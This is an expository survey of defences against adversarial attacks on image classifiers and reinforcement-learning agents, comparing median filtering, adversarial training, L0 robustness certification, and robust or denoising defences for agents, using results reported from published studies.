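A defender can filter the input before it reaches the network, train the network on altered inputs, or prove that no change of a given size can alter the network's output. Training against sparse changes has helped image classifiers the most, but the best result below still leaves more than a third of CIFAR-10 photographs open to an attacker who can change 20 pixels. The tests of agent defences described here used dense changes, which can alter every feature slightly.

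A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. Defensive distillation looked strong until Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA to get around it.

| Defence | Changes used in the tests | Did the attacker allow for the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Median filtering | Sparse (including JSMA) and dense | Only in a dense attack |
| Retraining on JSMA examples | Sparse (JSMA and two variants) | Yes |
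| Adversarial training against sparse changes | Sparse | Yes |
| Proof of L0 robustness | Any change to at most five pixels | Makes no difference |
| Robust training for agents | Dense | Yes |
| Detection and denoising for agents | Dense | Yes |

### Filtering out isolated pixels

In the 2015 experiment, the altered digits had larger differences between neighbouring pixels than the unaltered ones, which suggests smoothing the image as a defence. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window of pixels. If one pixel in a three-by-three window is white and the other eight are black, the median is black and the white pixel disappears. If an attacker instead brightens all nine pixels by 0.1, the median also rises by 0.1, so the filter does not remove the change.

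They also tried rounding every pixel to black or white, which has the opposite strengths. Rounding removes a change of 0.1 to a black pixel but can't undo a change from black to white. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits that the network classified correctly. Each attack used 100 digits, and the targeted attacks (JSMA and Carlini-Wagner) aimed for the next digit up:

| | No filter | 2 × 2 median | 3 × 3 median | Black or white |
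|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 27 | 62 | 82 | 50 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0 | 39 | 67 | 0 |
| FGSM | 54 | 61 | 59 | 92 |
| Repeated FGSM | 9 | 16 | 14 | 87 |
| Unaltered digits | 99.43 | 99.28 | 98.95 | 99.33 |

The two-by-two median filter is weaker against sparse attacks than the three-by-three filter, partly because its four pixels have two middle values and the program uses the greater one. Two white pixels in a black window are therefore enough to produce a white pixel, while a three-by-three window needs five.

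On CIFAR-10, the two-by-two filter raised accuracy on photographs altered by JSMA from 0% to 84%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones from 94.84% to 89.29%. It also raised accuracy from 8% to 56% against repeated FGSM and from 0% to 87% against a dense Carlini-Wagner attack. The filter is clearly more effective against sparse changes than dense ones on MNIST, but the difference is much smaller on photographs, where dense attacks need only tiny changes that smoothing can partly cancel.

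Xu and colleagues recommend using more than one filter. Their detector adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities before and after filtering, and rejects the input if the total is above a threshold. The total ranges from 0 to 2, and they chose thresholds that about 5% of unaltered images would exceed. A detector that combined several filters caught every successful JSMA attack on images of digits and 84% to 89% of those on photographs.

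JSMA stops as soon as the target class leads, which can help it avoid detection. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in the target class was only 43% for one of the two choices of target. Suppose the network gives the target 0.43, the correct class 0.40 and the other classes a total of 0.17. Even if filtering raises the correct class to 1, the total difference between the predictions before and after filtering is only 1.2. The three-by-three filter had a threshold of 1.94 on these photographs and caught just 4% to 8% of successful JSMA examples. It caught at least 75% of those from the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, which the network misclassified with higher confidence.

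The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, but only on MNIST and with a dense attack. The attacker penalised differences between the filtered and unfiltered predictions, and succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label counted as success. Many of the altered images looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When the researchers limited each pixel's change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. That limit also rules out JSMA's changes from black to white, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against a sparse attack designed to evade it.

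Such an attacker could group the changed pixels. On a black background, a white block of three by three pixels survives the larger median filter as a plus sign of five pixels. This would require changing more pixels, and the changes would be more visible. JSMA would also be poor at finding such blocks, because the derivative of a median is zero for every pixel except the one whose value is the median. A random search such as Sparse-RS doesn't use derivatives, so it wouldn't have this problem.

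Median filtering may work less well for game-playing agents. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels of a downscaled frame, so a filter that removes an attacker's white pixels could remove the ball too.

### Retraining on JSMA examples

Combey and colleagues added 20,000 altered digits, 2,000 per class, to the MNIST training set and trained a new network. They did this three times, making the digits with JSMA, its weighted variant or its Taylor variant. They then attacked the new networks with full access to their weights:

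| Success rate of the attack | Original network | Trained on JSMA | Trained on weighted JSMA | Trained on Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 77.94% | 77.61% | 76.42% |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 84.79% | 90.05% | 86.18% |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 85.08% | 92.01% | 87.36% |

Successful JSMA attacks also had to change more pixels, 54 to 56 on average instead of 45. Accuracy on unaltered test digits fell only slightly, from 99.49% to about 99.3%.

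Training on adversarial examples gives modest protection, and training on a stronger attack didn't increase it. The network trained on plain JSMA examples resisted both variants best, but there was only one network of each kind, so some of the differences may be chance. A network trained on a fixed set of examples learns to classify those digits correctly, but the attacker can compute a new Jacobian and find other examples that fool it.

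### Adversarial training against sparse changes

Adversarial training creates new adversarial examples throughout training, so they keep up with the network. Its goal is to choose weights θ that minimise the error L on the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(θ, x + δ) ], where δ changes at most k pixels

The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so Zhong and Liu approximated it with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD for each batch of images. They let the attack change up to 120 pixels during training, but 20 during testing. One version, sAT, trains on the altered images alone. Another, sTRADES, trains for correct answers on the original images and penalises the network when an altered image produces different probabilities. sTRADES produced the CIFAR-10 network that kept 61.7% accuracy with 20 changed pixels, while sAT kept 36.2%.

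Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, raised the sTRADES result to 65.5%. They argue that sparse training is unstable because a slight change in the weights can completely change which pixels are most damaging to alter, so the derivatives used for training change abruptly. To reduce these abrupt changes, they added random noise to the images and replaced the usual labels with softer ones based on the network's own past predictions. However, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 89.8% to 82.2%.

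Training took more than five hours on one graphics processor, mainly because each batch required 20 attack steps. Using a single step is much faster but can produce a network that resists only the attack it trained on. For example, a network trained with one-step sAT correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but its accuracy under the full set of attacks was zero. Making the one-step changes smaller didn't expose the weakness, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that the attack had been choosing the wrong pixels, not the wrong brightness. With softer labels, noise and the sTRADES penalty, one-step training reached 63.0% in 50 minutes.

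These accuracies come from sparse-AutoAttack, run with full access to the trained network. They are upper limits, since a better attack could find more mistakes. GRS found more mistakes than sparse-AutoAttack on the older sTRADES network, and might lower the 65.5% as well.

JSMA would be a poor test of these networks, because their derivatives can be misleading. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel had a correlation of −0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES. The derivatives seem less misleading on the improved 2025 network, where accuracy was only 6 points higher under Sparse-PGD than under the black-box search, compared with 20 points on the older network.

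The same doubt applies to the retraining experiment on MNIST. All of its attacks used derivatives, so the success rates may have fallen partly because the derivatives became less useful for finding adversarial examples, rather than because fewer existed.

### Does training against dense changes help?

Most adversarially trained image networks learn from dense changes, which help little against sparse ones. Zhong and Liu tested several such networks on CIFAR-10:

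| Changes used in training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy with 20 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, at most 8/255 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, at most 0.5 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, at most 12 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse, sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The limits explain much of this pattern. The L-infinity limit lets each colour value move by about 3% of its range, so the network never trains on a pixel that goes from black to white. The L2 limit lets one colour value move by half its range if nothing else changes. An L1 limit of 12 lets 12 colour values go from 0 to 1, enough to turn four pixels from black to white, which is closer to what a sparse attack does.

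A weak attack can make dense training look more useful than it is. PGD₀, an older sparse attack, left the L-infinity networks with accuracies of 21% to 29%, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary network.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) concludes that adversarial training helps, particularly against sparse changes. Two attacks generally had to change more features on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. This is compatible with the less favourable finding, because an attacker may need to change more pixels than before but still fewer than 20.

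### Proving that a few pixels can't change the answer

A certificate of L0 robustness is a proof that changing at most k pixels of a given image, to any values, will not alter the network's answer. It holds against any attacker, including one with the network's weights and unlimited computing time. Failed attacks don't provide this guarantee, since another attack might succeed.

Checking every possible change to a few pixels is impractical because there are too many combinations. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any brightness. Programs called verifiers instead replace the network with a simpler linear formula that never overestimates the correct class's lead. The verifier works out how much each pixel could reduce this lead, then subtracts the k largest reductions from it, where k is the number of pixels the attacker can change.

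Suppose the formula gives a lead of 3 on the original image, and the five largest possible reductions are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first four add up to 2.9, so the lead stays above zero and the image is safe against changes to four pixels. All five add up to 3.3, so the verifier can't prove that the image is safe against changes to five pixels. The image may still be safe, because the linear formula can underestimate the lead.

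The verifier then splits the problem into smaller ones. One method uses overlapping groups of pixels, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one group. For example, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the network is safe when an attacker can change any two pixels within each group, it is safe for every pair. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a way to choose good groups without constructing every candidate, which cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, computed tighter bounds, which made the leading verifier about three times as fast on its hardest tests.

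The verifier in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can also fix only some of the changed pixels and leave the others free. With a limit of five changed pixels, it might assume that pixel 100 is one of them and let the other four be anywhere. A single such proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels, and 784 proofs, one per pixel, cover every set. If a proof fails, the verifier fixes a second pixel and tries again. If all five are fixed and the result is still inconclusive, it passes the case to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or finds an adversarial example. Before starting, the verifier tests a sample of cases to estimate which way of splitting the problem will be fastest.

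With a limit of five pixels, FocusBranch completed the proof for 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and for 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier completed 42.5% and 61.4% respectively. The tests covered 13 networks and used mostly small greyscale images, with only ten photographs from CIFAR-10.

JSMA changed an average of 32 to 44 pixels in the targeted tests on MNIST, well above five. Since it changes two pixels per iteration, a five-pixel certificate rules out only attacks that finish within two iterations. Extending exact proofs to 32 pixels would require covering about 10⁵⁷ sets of pixels.

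Another way to certify robustness is to change the classifier instead of analysing an existing one. The modified classifier repeatedly hides most of the image at random, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over the results. If an attacker changes five of 784 pixels and each vote uses 45 random pixels, about 74% of the votes contain none of the changed ones, so the attacker cannot overturn a large enough majority. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends such guarantees to whether the correct class stays among the top few predictions. Some L0 certificates can therefore go beyond the limits of exact verifiers, but a classifier that uses only a small part of each image is likely to make more mistakes.

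### Training agents for the worst observation

An agent needs a defence that accounts for later steps, because a wrong action may be harmless or may ruin the rest of the episode. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, describes the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. As in Russo and Proutiere's analysis of attacks, an adversary shows the agent an altered state ŝ instead of the true state s, but here the defender chooses the policy. The altered state must come from a permitted set B(s). The value of a policy π against the worst adversary is:

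V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) ], summed over all actions a

Unlike in an ordinary decision process, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

The permitted set B(s) could contain every observation with at most k changed features, so the theory also covers sparse attacks. Finding the worst observation in such a set again requires choosing the worst pixels to change. In practice, researchers usually let every feature change but limit the size of the change. A policy that is safe against small changes to every pixel is not guaranteed to be safe when one pixel changes from black to white.

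One training method penalises the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities on the true observation and on any permitted alteration of it. If the probabilities barely change, the agent's return can't fall much, and Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the fall. SA-DQN, their version for agents that learn action values, penalises the agent when an altered observation could make it value another action above the one it rates highest on the true observation.

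A later method, ATLA, alternates between training an attacker and training the agent. The attacker learns to alter observations so that the agent earns as little reward as possible, and the agent learns to cope with that attacker. This prepares the agent for attackers that plan ahead, but the agent has to fail repeatedly during training, which could damage a real robot. ATLA can also reduce the agent's performance when nobody is attacking.

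### Detecting and repairing observations

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) left the trained policy unchanged and placed two networks in front of it. The first, the detector, learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If any feature of a new observation differs too much from the detector's version, the second network, the denoiser, replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one. The researchers trained the denoiser by attacking recorded observations, so no robot had to act under attack during training.

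The defence was tested on five simulated robot tasks against four kinds of dense attack. In one test, an attack that pushed the agent's action as far as possible from its original choice reduced a running robot's return to 1,770. With the defence, the robot's return under the same attack was 8,946. Without an attack, the defended agents kept at least 91% of their original return.

The defended agents beat ATLA in five of ten cases when each agent is judged by its worst result across the four attacks. However, four of those wins came from agents trained with TD3, while the ATLA agents were trained with PPO, a different learning algorithm. Among PPO agents, ATLA had the better worst result in four of five tasks. For example, ATLA's running robot scored at least 4,617 under attack, compared with 3,765 for the defended PPO robot. Without an attack, the defended robot scored 7,634 and ATLA's scored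 6,294.

Xiong and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the detector and denoiser. The agent's return fell by at most 28% compared with the original attacks, and in one case it rose by 63%. An attacker who knows more can always repeat the earlier attack, so a higher return means the new attack was poorly optimised. A stronger attack might do more damage than these did.

Sparse changes might be easier to detect than dense ones because the detector measures the largest difference in any single feature, and JSMA makes large changes to individual features. Repairing them could be harder because the denoiser was trained only on dense attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could make smaller changes to more features to avoid detection.

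### Does certified training make agents less adaptable?

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) argues that robust training can create new weaknesses. It cites Korkmaz's 2023 finding that certified adversarial training methods, such as SA-DQN, limit how well agents generalise. The 2023 study compared adversarial changes with natural ones, such as a difference in screen brightness.

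In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz took each state in ten episodes of an Atari game and computed the direction in which a small change to the picture would most quickly shift the agent's preferences, then found the direction that these states had most in common. Agents with certified training were sensitive to different parts of the picture from ordinary agents, and their sensitivity varied much more over time. The training therefore seems to have moved some of the weaknesses instead of removing them.

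Supporters of certified training could reply that its guarantee covers only small changes within a stated limit, so a failure under different lighting doesn't contradict it. But the agent may have to work under different lighting, so a stronger reply would be to show that agents can keep the guarantee without losing performance under natural changes.

Xiong and colleagues leave the policy unchanged, which avoids any harm from retraining it. But their detector learns what normal observations look like, so it might also flag an unfamiliar but harmless scene as an attack.
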